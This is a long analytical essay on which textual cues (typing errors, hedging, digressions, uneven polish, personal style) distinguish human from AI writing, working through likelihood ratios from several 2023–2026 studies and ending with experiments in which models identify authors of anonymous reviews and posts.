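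Human error rates also change over time. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) used a Gemini model to count typing slips, misspellings and wrong plurals in peer reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The rate fell from 7.79 errors per 1,000 words in 2017 to 5.54 in 2024, and the share of reviews with no errors rose from 31.4% in 2023 to 37.8% in 2024. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were using AI to write or refine their reviews, but they call the evidence very soft and acknowledge that spellcheckers could have the same effect. The spellchecker explanation is worth taking seriously because the decline began years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

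These figures are out of date, since they describe models from 2023 and 2024 and people who had only begun to write with them. Newer models may make even fewer mistakes, which would make a mistake stronger evidence of a human author. More people may also let software correct their writing now, in which case a clean text would be weaker evidence of an AI author.

### What three errors are worth

Take a text of 300 words, and suppose that errors occur independently of one another at a constant rate. The number of errors then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting rare, independent events. At Kleinberg and colleagues' rates, a person makes 2.31 errors in 300 words on average and a model makes 0.36. For a text with k errors,

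likelihood ratio of human to AI = (2.31 ÷ 0.36)ᵏ × e^(0.36 − 2.31) ≈ 6.4ᵏ × 0.14

The middle column of the table shows the results. Finding no errors in a text favours an AI author by about 7 to 1, and finding three favours a human author by about 38 to 1.

| Errors in 300 words | If all people make errors at the same rate | If people's rates vary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 1 for AI | 1.7 to 1 for AI |
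| 1 | 1.1 to 1 for AI | 1.4 to 1 for AI |
| 2 | 6 to 1 for a human | 2.4 to 1 for a human |
| 3 | 38 to 1 for a human | 14 to 1 for a human |

The middle column is too optimistic because errors cluster by writer, with some people making five in a paragraph and others almost never making one. The advice texts averaged about 195 words. At that length, if everyone had made mistakes at the same rate, the human texts would have had a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 mistakes per 100 words, but the actual figure was 1.25. The right-hand column allows for this by giving each person their own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution with about the right spread. It keeps the models' rate constant because their texts varied about as much as a Poisson distribution predicts.

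The biggest change is in the first row. If everyone made mistakes at the same rate, only 10% of people would write 300 words without one. With varying rates, about 42% would, so a text without mistakes is very weak evidence of who wrote it. The right-hand column is only a rough approximation, but it fits the data better. For 200-word texts, counting mistakes would identify the human text in about 83% of pairs if all people had the same rate, and in about 67% if rates varied. Kleinberg and colleagues observed 69% to 73%.

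The peer reviews also suggest that errors cluster in some reviews. Of the 2024 reviews, 37.8% had none. If the errors had been evenly spread, a share that high would require a typical review to be about 175 words long, which would be very short for a peer review.

A single error is very weak evidence of either human or model authorship. A typical person would have made two or three, and a model sometimes makes one, by the spellchecker's count. But the spellchecker may have flagged some correct words in the models' text because they were missing from its dictionary. A reader who can see that the error is "furioulsy" and not an unusual surname therefore has stronger evidence of human authorship than the table suggests.

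Correction reduces the ratios further, because spellcheckers and editors remove errors from human text before readers see it. Nearly every newspaper article is free of errors, whoever wrote it, so the absence of errors is almost no evidence of who the author was. It may mean more in a hurried chat message, which people correct less, but the text is so short that even a careless writer could make no errors.

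The difference between the two columns can change the verdict. Suppose again that AI writes nineteen essays in twenty, so the odds of a human author start at 1 to 19. Three errors at 38 to 1 would raise the probability of a human author to 67%. At 14 to 1 they would raise it to only 42%, and AI would still be the more likely author.

### Realistic slips and random noise

Error counts don't distinguish between kinds of error. Researchers usually sort typing slips into four types: replacing a letter, inserting one, leaving one out and swapping two. People's slips reflect the keyboard layout. They hit the key next to the right one, so "ideas" becomes "ideaa", or catch a second key and type "greenm". They also swap letters when one hand gets ahead of the other.

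Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built these regularities into a program called MulTypo. It replaces a letter only with one next to it on the keyboard for the text's language, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It makes more errors in long words and fewer at the beginnings of words. It doesn't change numbers, since that could change the problem in the text.

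The researchers then showed people sentences with MulTypo's slips and sentences with the same four types of change made at random, ignoring the keyboard layout. English readers judged an average of 10.00 out of 15 sentences natural with MulTypo's slips, but only 4.79 with the random ones. For German readers, the averages were 8.93 and 5.27. Only Arabic showed no significant difference. English readers still found a third of the sentences with MulTypo's slips unnatural, perhaps because the test changed up to 70% of the words, far more than any typist would get wrong.

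Realistic slips also reduced the accuracy of the language models in the study less than random ones did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had seen similar slips in their training text. If so, the models have learned something about which errors people make. An ideal predictor would treat a plausible slip and a random one as different evidence. A person might well type "ideaa", but "ideps" is less likely because P is far from A on the keyboard. Neither a typist nor a language model writing normally is likely to produce a page full of errors like "ideps". The best explanation may be that a program damaged the text after it was written, in which case the damage reveals little about the author.

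### Do models use the cue?

Human readers in Kleinberg and colleagues' experiments hardly treated mistakes as evidence of human authorship. The correlation between the number of mistakes in a text and how human it seemed to readers was 0.19 when writers had plain instructions and 0.07 when they were told to sound human. The readers relied much more on vocabulary. Rarer words made a text seem less human, with correlations of −0.56 and −0.27 under the same two sets of instructions.

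Kleinberg and colleagues cite earlier research on text by GPT-2 and GPT-3, which found that people took grammatical problems as a sign of AI when they were a sign of human authorship. A language model could have picked up the same mistaken belief from its training text.

The available evidence on language models as judges comes mostly from their written explanations. Desai and colleagues print part of Claude Opus 5.5's explanation for a human-written poem about a butterfly who longs to be "a catterpillar, anomonoyous and free". The model correctly judged that the ideas were human, but it quoted the misspelt line as evidence of an unusual wish rather than of human error. It attributed its verdict to the reversal of the usual story about caterpillars and the quick, unexplained ending, which suggested a human author, probably a young one.

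The example shows that a model can quote a glaring error and give a different reason for its verdict, but not that the model ignored the spelling. This part of the explanation is about ideas, and the model judged the prose, including spelling, separately. The misspellings may also have contributed to the impression of a young writer without appearing among the reasons.

Desai and colleagues' catalogue of features that models cite is not much more help. The entries they chose to compare with earlier research concern matters such as hedging and tailored advice, not spelling. Yuan and colleagues searched explanations for eight groups of cues, of which "fluency and polish" is about the closest to surface errors. Their two methods of analysis agreed most clearly on four other groups: structure, generic language, specific detail and coherence.

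Yuan and colleagues' examples also show that a model may not attribute a flaw to the author. GPT-5.5 put omissions in one human text down to extraction or formatting faults, and correctly judged the text human. The researchers list such artefacts among the features that different models interpret differently. The effect of a missing word on the authorship estimate depends on whether the model treats it as a writer's slip, a copying fault or a sign of a malfunctioning program.

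The evidence about error-free text is better. The strongest models in Desai and colleagues' study almost never mistook human-written English prose for AI writing, although the collection includes news, fiction and encyclopedia articles, many of which must have been free of errors. A model that treated the absence of errors as strong evidence of AI authorship would have misclassified far more of these texts. Current frontier models evidently give it little weight, at least when there is plenty of other evidence, which is roughly in line with the recommendation in the right-hand column of the table.

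It is harder to say how much an error affects a model's judgment of who wrote a text. An experiment like the one Desai and colleagues did with dates, but changing only the errors, would measure this. A useful version would test misspellings, keyboard slips and random noise separately. It would also record the probabilities, since a model that already puts 99% on one answer is unlikely to change its verdict.

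### Second-language writers and false accusations

Errors carried over from another language should be good evidence of a human author, because a model writing ordinary English has no first language to interfere. A missing article or odd preposition is also harder to explain as a formatting accident than a missing letter is. One might therefore expect second-language writers to be less likely than others to be falsely accused of using a language model.

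Second-language writers who make grammar errors are not necessarily less likely to be mistaken for a language model, because errors are only one of the cues. Many older detectors scored a text by how predictable its words were, assuming that models choose predictable words. Someone writing in a second language with a limited vocabulary may also choose predictable words, and these detectors did not specifically count a missing article as evidence of human authorship.

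Desai and colleagues include 657 essays by learners of English in their collection but don't report a separate error rate for them. If these essays were among the 9,687 English documents used to count false accusations, the overall figures limit how high that rate could be. Claude Opus 5.5 made about ten false accusations in that set. Even if all ten were against learners, they would amount to only 1.5% of the learners' essays. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made about 200 false accusations, an overall rate of 2.15%, so its rate for learners could be much higher than that.

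Correction creates a different risk, because a student who asks an AI system to fix the grammar in their own essay loses the errors that pointed to a human author and may add wording that the system tends to use. Under Desai and colleagues' definition, a verdict of "AI prose" would be correct, but a teacher who took it to mean that the student had not done the work would be wrong. People who need help with their English have the most reason to use such tools, so any rule that treats clean prose as suspicious will tend to harm them most.

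Requiring errors as proof of human authorship would also be unfair, because by the estimate above, around two in five people would write 300 words without one, and many of the rest would have corrected theirs.

### Errors that models add on purpose

Errors are easy to imitate, which is an objection to treating them as evidence of human authorship, but in 2024 models trying to pass as human did not imitate them by default. When Kleinberg and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to sound human, it replaced "dear friend" with "hey", used shorter and more common words, and added slang such as "lol", but its spelling mistakes fell from 0.15 to 0.09 per 100 words. Across four experiments, readers rated the models' texts 17% to 41% more human when the models had been instructed this way.

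That result describes a model that wasn't asked for errors, but a user can ask for them. A program can also insert typos that most readers find natural, as MulTypo shows. So the objection is right in principle, and the remaining question is how much imitation it takes to make errors unreliable as evidence of human authorship.

A small share of AI texts with imitated errors is enough to weaken this evidence. Suppose that 5% of AI texts contain errors at the human rate and the other 95% are as clean as before. With varying human rates, three errors in 300 words then favour a human by about 8 to 1 instead of 14 to 1. If a quarter of AI texts contain imitated errors, the ratio drops to about 3 to 1. Unedited AI texts so rarely contain three errors that a few imitations soon outnumber them. In general, if a share s of AI texts imitates human errors perfectly, no pattern of errors can favour a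 human by more than 1/s to 1. The ratio could fall below 1 for some patterns if imitators add more errors than people usually leave or choose ones that people rarely make.

Imitation weakens the evidence from errors but hardly affects the evidence from clean text. With 5% imitation, the absence of errors still favours AI by about 1.6 to 1, compared with 1.7 to 1 before. Spellcheckers do weaken the evidence from clean text.

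The more a detector relies on errors, therefore, the more easily imitated errors can fool it. Wu and colleagues report that GECScore remains reliable when software paraphrases AI text, but a paraphrase normally has as few errors as the original, so this does not test imitated errors. A judge that also considers vocabulary, structure and ideas has other evidence to use, and the strong models in Desai and colleagues' study cite many such features.

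A base model, by contrast, learns from its training text how strongly an error suggests a human author. Nearly every typing slip in text from before 2023 came from a person, so a model trained mostly on that text should treat slips as strong evidence of human authorship, even if imitation has since made them much less reliable. A model trained on the web of 2026 has seen far more AI text, and the more of that text contains deliberate errors, the less weight the model should give to an error.

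## Hedging and digressions

AI text rarely contains typing errors unless somebody asks for them, but models often hedge unprompted. Someone who adds "perhaps" and "in many cases" to an essay to make it look human may therefore make it look more like a chatbot wrote it.

The effect probably depends on the kind of hedge. A general hedge, such as "this may depend on many factors", weakens a whole passage without identifying a possible error, and it would fit almost any claim. A specific hedge, such as "I am not sure the bound holds at n = 2", names a step that the reader can check by trying n = 2. To write a useful specific hedge, an author has to know where the argument might fail.

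### Softening as a sign of AI writing

In the explanations that Desai and colleagues analysed, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol cite hedged assertions as evidence of AI prose. The researchers present this as a match with earlier findings, including those in *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The match is weaker support than it sounds, because the catalogue of cited features has 251 entries and Desai and colleagues print two per earlier study, chosen because they agree with it. With so many entries, some agreement is easy to find, and the selection doesn't show how many entries conflict with earlier work.

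Argument collapse is the tendency of different models to make the same few arguments. Kim and colleagues measured it by comparing human and model essays on the same debate questions. The 1,487 human essays came from Room for Debate, a New York Times series that ended in 2018, and from longer forums in the Boston Review. Five models from different companies wrote 23,381 essays. In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' main arguments when each model was represented by one argument.

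One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models recommended keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and being moderate about the rest. Two of the nine human writers took much the same position, while others wrote about religious purification, advertising or the futility of trying to control suburban life.

Kim and colleagues call the models' shared position hedged, along with many of the supporting arguments that models repeat, but little of the wording they quote is tentative. One of their examples of a "hedged generality", from Gemini, is that a global framework "must guarantee surrogates comprehensive medical care". This is a hedge only in that it names a goal hardly anyone would oppose and no measure for reaching it. A model had also extracted and summarised the supporting arguments before the comparison, so the wording may not be the original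 author's. This evidence is therefore about softened ideas, whereas the feature in the catalogue is about softened prose, and an essay can have either without the other.

The closest thing to a count of hedges is a measure of how firmly each essay took a side. In debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. The other 23.9% of human essays and 36.6% of AI essays were weak or neutral, so a weak or neutral stance favours AI authorship by about 1.5 to 1. If both kinds of author were equally common, such a stance would raise the probability of an AI author from 50% to about 60%. Telling the models to make their essays as varied as possible raised their share of strong stances only to 66.4%.

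Even this modest ratio may be too high for ordinary writing, because the New York Times invited its contributors to a debate, and people with firm opinions are more likely to receive and accept such an invitation. A teacher marking undergraduate essays would probably see many more weak stances from human authors. The model-assigned labels are also rough, matching one researcher's labels on only 70% of a sample of 20 essays.

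Neither study counts words such as "may" and "perhaps" in human and AI text, so neither shows how strongly a single hedge suggests human authorship. Ten hedges by one author, like repeated misspellings, are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Yuan and colleagues searched models' explanations for eight groups of cues, including hedging, but they report no frequencies for it. Their search terms include "may" and "might", which would also match a judging model's own caution, as in "the author may be a student".

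Kim and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes models towards safe, widely acceptable answers. In a partial test, six automatic evaluators all ranked essays with common arguments above essays with rare ones. When a human and a model made the same main argument, two evaluators trained on human preferences ranked the model's essay higher in every debate. Post-training often uses evaluators of this kind, so the explanation is plausible, though the test doesn't separate hedging from other features of the essays that might have affected the rankings. If the explanation is right, softening is evidence of an AI assistant in particular, because a base model continuing a human essay should soften its claims no more than human essayists do.

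### Calibrated claims and flagged gaps

Pointed doubt is harder to classify, and the most relevant evidence comes from a different task. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five frontier models to name the company behind each text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On texts from the other eight companies, Fable 5.2 did best, at 35%. The models rarely identified the exact model that wrote a text. Of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, Fable 5.2 named the right model for one.

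The judging models explained their answers, and the researchers combined the explanations into a writing profile of each company.

| Company | Habits that the judging models cite | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hedged and calibrated claims, flagged gaps in the evidence, aphorisms | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last item in a list |
| Anthropic | Charity towards opposing views, dry wit, quiet endings | Spaces around dashes |
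| Google | Stacked adjectives, intensifiers, clichés, invented sources and quotations | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

Opus 5.5 and Argon treat calibrated claims and flagged gaps as signs that GPT wrote a news article, though a reader might take either as a sign of a careful human author. A calibrated claim is one whose stated confidence fits the evidence for it. Flagging a gap means saying that information is missing instead of inventing it. Both are closer to doubt about a specific point than to general hedging.

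The task may have encouraged GPT to flag gaps in its information. For each news article, the models received only a topic and a length, so they had no facts to report beyond what they already knew. A writer in that position has to invent details, leave them out or admit that they are missing. GPT would have less reason to flag gaps if it had a reporter's notes.

The profiles also compare AI companies with one another, not with people. A profile includes a cue if it featured in the explanations for at least a quarter of a company's texts of one kind, and did so at least 1.5 times as often as for any other company. A cue can therefore be typical of one company's models and still be evidence of a human author. For example, human reporters also flag gaps in what is known, such as when the police have not released the cause of a fire. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of human news reports flag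 a gap, compared with 45% of GPT's, 10% of Claude's and 10% of Gemini's. If the three models write equally many reports, about 22% of AI reports flag a gap. A flagged gap is then nearly twice as common in human reports as in AI reports, even though GPT flags gaps 4.5 times as often as Claude or Gemini.

Profiles can also spread from one company to another. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and found Claude's dry wit in them. Anthropic has accused both companies of distillation (training a model on another model's output). A cue specific to one company's models today may therefore appear in several companies' models within a year.

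### Digressions and their neighbours

Digressions are passages the argument could do without. They are easy to confuse with anecdotes, specific details and self-interruptions, for which there is separate evidence. An anecdote briefly recounts something that happened, and it may be the best support an argument has. A specific detail, such as a street name or a price, can occur in any sentence without changing the subject. In a self-interruption, the author breaks off to correct or qualify a statement, as in "the bound holds for every n, or rather for every n above 2".

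Gemini 4 Argon lists mid-sentence self-correction as typical of Claude's stories, even though it looks like a good sign of a human author. People correct themselves this way when they speak or write quickly. Opus 5.5's profile of Claude does not list the habit, so it may be one judge's impression. Argon also associates parenthetical asides with Claude, and reports them in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Desai and colleagues had asked which AI model wrote the text, so these findings show only that models produce such interruptions often enough for another model to associate them with Claude, not that a self-correction would make Argon less likely to attribute a text to a person.

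### How closely stories and essays keep to one line

The largest source of evidence on digression is *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a study of fiction. A model turned each of 10,272 published short stories into a writing prompt of at most 120 words, and five models then wrote a story from every prompt. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about each of the resulting 61,608 stories, including how often the story jumps in time and whether the narrator addresses the reader.

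A classifier that used only the answers about narrative organisation, not style, separated human from AI stories with an F1 score of 93.2%. (The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms.) Rewriting clichés and overblown prose in 278 of Gemini's stories lowered the detection score only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Changes to the wording will therefore have little effect on a judge that considers organisation.

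None of the 30 features that best separated the two groups is called digression, but several are related to it:

| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Subplots that echo the main theme | 42% | 21% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Names a real text or author | 47% | 24% |
| Jumps in time (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Unity of theme (scale of 1 to 5) | 4.41 | 4.74 |

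Human authors are about twice as likely as AI ones to include a subplot in a story. But 99% of the human stories have either no subplots or subplots that echo the main theme, so almost none have subplots that contrast with the theme or are unrelated to it. These figures are evidence that complexity suggests a human author, but they give very little evidence that irrelevance does.

Asides to the reader are closer to true digressions. The possible answers were "never", "occasional asides" and "frequent". If these count as 0, 1 and 2, the average was 0.28 for human stories and 0.07 for AI stories. The share of stories with any asides would be highest if they were all occasional and lowest if they were all frequent, so it was between 14% and 28% for human stories and between 3.5% and 7% for AI stories. The likelihood ratio of an aside is therefore between 2 and 8 in favour of a human author.

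The prompts may exaggerate these differences. The models wrote from 120-word summaries that kept the premise but dropped most of the detours, while the human authors had no summary to follow. The human stories in the test set were also longer, averaging 6,418 words to the models' 4,523, which left more room for subplots. Russell and colleagues checked that their classifier works equally well on stories of similar length, but they did not correct the percentages for individual features for length.

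The study does provide an outside check on one of the company profiles. It measured how strongly events escalate in each story and found the least escalation in those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which favoured quiet endings. Opus 5.5 likewise listed quiet endings as typical of Claude. The two studies shared some texts but used different methods, so at least this part of the profile seems to describe a real habit.

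Essays differ in a similar way. Kim and colleagues had a model label the role of every paragraph. After a paragraph of support, the models' New York Times essays moved on to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for human essays, which more often continued with further support. Only 71.5% of human paragraphs consisted of argument, while the rest explained, narrated or described. The models' share was 89.7%, even when they were told to vary the flow of the argument as widely as possible. The human essays were less direct, but these figures don't show that the writers strayed from the subject, because an argument may need explanatory paragraphs.

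### Personal experience and concrete detail

Anecdotes have misled human judges before. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people self-descriptions like those on dating, professional and home-rental sites. Participants could not reliably tell which ones AI had written. They associated first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family with human authors, but these were poor guides. AI text that used these features seemed more human to them than text written by people.

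Some models mistake a personal voice for evidence of human authorship. Yuan and colleagues describe a travel piece by Mixtral, one of the oldest models in their study, that included an invented personal recollection. Mixtral later classified the piece as human-written, treating the recollection and sensory details as lived experience. GPT-5.5 identified stock travel phrases and a decorative anecdote in the same text and correctly classified it as machine-written. In another case, GPT-4o attributed four of six AI-written conversations about academic pressure to people because they were empathetic and conversational. It correctly classified the other two, which had a more regular structure. These examples were selected by the researchers and don't show how often models err, but they suggest that a personal voice misled older models and that at least one newer model can avoid this mistake.

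Specific detail is a related cue. Four of the six models in this part of the study identified some AI texts correctly and mistook others for human writing, and all four mentioned specifics or evidence more often when they were mistaken. Mixtral did so in 65.6% of its mistakes and 40.0% of its correct verdicts, and the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 77.8% and 62.4%. The counts include both praise and complaints, because an explanation that a text "lacks concrete examples" contains the same search terms. That probably explains why GPT-5.5, which made no mistakes on these texts, mentioned specifics in 91.7% of its explanations.

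The kind of detail seems to matter more than the amount. In fiction, Russell and colleagues found more sensory description in AI stories than in human ones, and 82% of the AI stories drew heavily on smell, compared with 57% of the human stories. Mixtral had therefore treated sensory detail as a sign of human writing even though it is more common in AI text, at least in fiction. Names of real books and authors do suggest a human author, and Desai and colleagues report that frontier models treat precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas. That cue may be becoming less useful too, since Opus 5.5 and Argon both describe Claude's opinion pieces as dense with accurate real-world detail.

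### One paragraph in four versions

An invented piece of elementary mathematics makes the distinctions easier to see. The plain version reads:

For every whole number n from 5 up, 2ⁿ is larger than n². At n = 5, the two sides are 32 and 25. Going from n to n + 1 doubles the left side and multiplies the right side by (1 + 1/n)², which is below 2 from n = 3 on, so the left side stays larger.

The softened version makes the same points less firmly:

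> For larger whole numbers, 2ⁿ generally tends to exceed n². At n = 5, for instance, the two sides are 32 and 25. Going from n to n + 1 doubles the left side and multiplies the right side by (1 + 1/n)², which is typically below 2, although this may depend on several factors. So the left side will usually stay ahead.

The other two versions each add one sentence to the plain text, just before the conclusion. The version with pointed doubt adds "I am not sure it is below 2 at n = 2, but the argument only starts at 5." The version with a digression adds "It is odd, by the way, that we print exponents so small when they do so much."

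The studies give no basis for predicting how a model would judge the plain version. It is much shorter than most of the texts that frontier models judge well, and either a student or a model could easily have written it. The studies do provide some evidence of how each change might move the estimate.

Softening should move the estimate for the prose towards AI. This prediction has the most support, because frontier models cite hedged assertions as an AI cue and the models' essays did take weaker stances. The size of the shift is unknown. If the ratio of 1.5 from the debates applied here, a model's estimated probability of a human author would fall from 50% to about 40%, but there is no particular reason to expect a ratio from opinion essays to hold for a proof. The hedges are also out of place here, because nothing in the inequality depends on other factors, and a strong judge might give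 them more weight for that reason.

The evidence on pointed doubt is mixed. The added sentence is a hedge, which could count as evidence of AI prose, but it also contains a precise technical detail, which could count as evidence of human ideas. A model that rates prose and ideas separately might move its two estimates in opposite directions. If it had already rated the text as probably AI-written, the admission of uncertainty might lead it to attribute the text to GPT. The use of the first person might raise an older model's estimate of human authorship but not a newer one's. None of the studies shows which of these effects would be largest.

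A single stray sentence in a proof probably moves the estimate slightly towards a human author, if it has any effect. Human stories and essays are less direct than model-written ones, but the evidence for this concerns whole subplots and paragraphs, which are much larger digressions. If the sentence is dryly witty, it could also make a human author seem less likely, because frontier models associate dry wit with Claude.

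A fair test would need two more versions, because each added sentence changes the paragraph in more than one way. The sentence expressing doubt introduces the case n = 2 as well as uncertainty about it, so it should be compared with a sentence that discusses the same case confidently: "It is 2.25 at n = 2, but the argument only starts at 5." The digression should be compared with a relevant sentence of about the same length, such as another worked example showing that the two sides are 64 and 36 at n = 6.

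## Uneven polish and idiosyncratic style

A hedge or a digression can fit into one sentence, but readers notice uneven polish only by comparing parts of the same text, such as three careful opening pages and a last section of notes without verbs. To recognize an idiosyncratic style, they have to compare the text with other people's writing. A columnist who never uses a semicolon, writes "anyhow" for "anyway" and likes to end on a question probably keeps these habits in every column, and few other columnists share all of them.

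Uneven polish is therefore a change within a text, while idiosyncratic style is a habit that persists through it, and either can occur without the other. A good editor can polish an eccentric writer's entire essay without removing its eccentricity, and a rushed student report may be uneven but otherwise ordinary in style.

### Measuring variation and distance

The simplest variation to measure is in sentence length. Sentences of 4, 31, 9, 22 and 14 words have an average length of 16 and a standard deviation of about 9.6, or 0.60 of the average. Sentences of 15, 17, 16, 14 and 18 words have the same average, but their standard deviation is only 0.09 of the average.

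Variation in word predictability can be measured similarly, by how much the average surprisal differs from sentence to sentence. A word's surprisal is −log₂ of the probability that a language model gives it, so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. The Decoder explains that GPTZero, a commercial detector, uses both the predictability of the words and its variation, on the assumption that language models write more uniformly than people.

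Both measures capture rhythm better than polish, because a careful writer may put a four-word sentence after a long one on purpose. Counting the errors in each part of a text captures polish better. Suppose a report in four equal parts has eight errors, seven of them in the last part. If errors occurred independently and at a constant rate, the chance that at least seven would fall in the same part would be about 1 in 650, so the writer very likely took less care at the end.

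For style, a common measure is Burrows' Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. It uses the most common words, such as "of" and "but", because people use them whatever the subject and hardly notice how often. Each word's frequency in a writer's text becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for a reference corpus. The distance between writers A and B over n words is then

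Δ(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) ÷ n

Desai and colleagues applied the formula to AI models, using 150 common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. The same formula can measure how idiosyncratic a writer is by comparing the writer with the corpus average, whose z-scores are all zero. If word use followed a normal curve, a typical writer would score about 0.8 and an unusual one would score higher.

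Delta needs a lot of text, and two paragraphs are rarely enough to establish how often a writer habitually uses a word. A word that makes up 3% of someone's writing should occur about six times in 200 words, but chance moves that count up or down by about 40%. In 5,000 words, chance moves the count by only about 8%.

### Two explanations for an uneven text

A text that mixes rough and smooth passages may come from a human author who ran out of time, or from one who pasted half of a draft into an AI system and asked for better wording. An AI system working alone is a less likely explanation, since it has no deadline and no reason to neglect the last section unless asked to.

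The consequences are easiest to see with invented figures for a batch of reports:

| Who wrote the report | Share of all reports | How many of these are uneven | Share of the uneven reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| A person, with AI rewriting some passages | 30% | 40% | 54% |
| AI alone | 20% | 2% | 2% |

Uneven polish raises the probability that a person wrote at least part of a report from 80% to 98%, but lowers the probability that a person wrote all of it from 50% to 45%. It is therefore a human cue only when the judge is deciding whether a person wrote any of the report.

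Style could help separate the two explanations. If one hurried person wrote everything, the rough passages should share the smooth ones' habits, such as the missing semicolons or the "anyhow". If an AI system rewrote some passages, those habits should disappear in the polished passages. This is only a prediction, and short passages would make it hard to check, for the reason just given.

The closest evidence comes from documents in which AI prose expresses human ideas. Even the three strongest models that Desai and colleagues ran on their whole collection missed the AI prose in nearly a fifth of these documents, though they seldom missed it in documents written entirely by AI. Weaker models did much worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 90% of fully AI prose but only 39% of AI prose that expressed human ideas. ProseLens, a detector trained for the task, recognised 94% and 46% respectively.

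Some of these answers may have been scored as errors only because the researchers counted even lightly edited documents as AI prose. If AI rewrote two of a document's five paragraphs, a model that estimated AI's share at 0.4 would be correct but still be marked wrong. The detector Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold, so it can classify as human a lightly edited essay that the researchers would count as AI prose.

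Progress has still been fast. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, got both the prose and the ideas right in 25% of a sample of 294 such documents. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 73% ten months later, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 81%. *AI writers have a consistent stylometric footprint, but AI editors do not* (Shan et al., 2026) is the source of one of the datasets. If the claim in its title holds widely, AI-edited text may remain difficult even for strong judges, because it has no single style for them to learn.

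None of these figures shows how a model treats a document that mixes rough and polished passages, because the models gave one estimate for the whole document. Yuan and colleagues note that detection is even harder when the judge must say who wrote each segment.

In one case of mixed authorship, a model did cite rough prose as its reason. People had written stories in their own words from a model's ideas, including one about a lantern and a firefly. For that story, Claude Fable 5.2 put AI's share at 90% for the ideas and 10% for the prose, correctly identifying the ideas as mostly AI's and the prose as mostly human. It attributed the ideas to AI because of their stock choices and the stated moral. For the prose, it cited unidiomatic and ungrammatical slips such as "mistook greatness with size" as the deciding evidence. Because the model cited these slips, they are a stronger candidate for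 a cue it actually uses than the misspelling of "caterpillar" in the butterfly poem, though citing them doesn't prove that it used them.

Models can also treat uniform polish as evidence of AI authorship. GPT-5.5 correctly judged one of its own texts, a short explanation of the ideal gas law, to be machine-written. In the reasoning that Yuan and colleagues print, it described the text as highly polished and evenly structured, and said it lacked personal perspective, unusual phrasing, mistakes, specific contextual details and variation. Several of the six imperfections are on that list, and the model treated their absence as a sign of AI. Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues in which models tended to attribute high-quality text to GPT or Claude regardless of who had written it. That tendency would lead models to mistake skilled human writing for AI text, but the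 strongest current models seem to have lost it or to give it little weight, since they almost never label human writing as AI-generated.

### Naming the author of a single text

The best evidence that models notice individual style comes from experiments in which Desai and colleagues asked them to name a text's author. The models saw one text at a time, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples for comparison. Memory of the texts could not have helped much, because each of the 18,677 texts had either never been publicly linked to its author or been published after the models' training data ended.

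Most of the texts were 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Hal Daumé III, who co-chaired its programme, ran this part alone so that his co-authors never saw the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them, Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%. These figures allow for small differences in the name, such as an abbreviated first name, but Fable 5.2 still scored 50% when the name had to match exactly. The reviews were written more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so people almost certainly wrote them.

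Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 31% of 1,258 recent comments on Reddit, where most people use invented names. The share was 79% in a forum about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. Among 206 recent stories and novel excerpts, it named every author whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on the reading site Goodreads, but only 4% of authors without a Goodreads profile. It also did better on longer stories, naming the author for 4 of the 29 under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words.

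In all these cases, a model can recognise a style only if it is already familiar with it, presumably from its training data. Nobody outside the companies can search that data, so Desai and colleagues gave each model a name and asked it to rate how well it knew the person, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but identified 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. Opus 5.5's ratings of Reddit accounts were a better predictor of which ones it would recognise than the accounts' posting activity.

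Reasoning for longer helped mainly with slightly familiar accounts, where Fable 5.2 went from 8% correct at its lowest effort setting to 38% at its highest. At both settings, it was right almost 90% of the time with very familiar accounts and less than 10% of the time with unfamiliar ones. Longer reasoning seems to help a model retrieve a faint memory of someone's writing, but it cannot make up for having no memory of it.

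The models' confidence scores also gave some indication of whether their answers were right. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers on the public texts, and 87% of those were correct. It gave the wrong name with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of all its answers.

### What gives an author away

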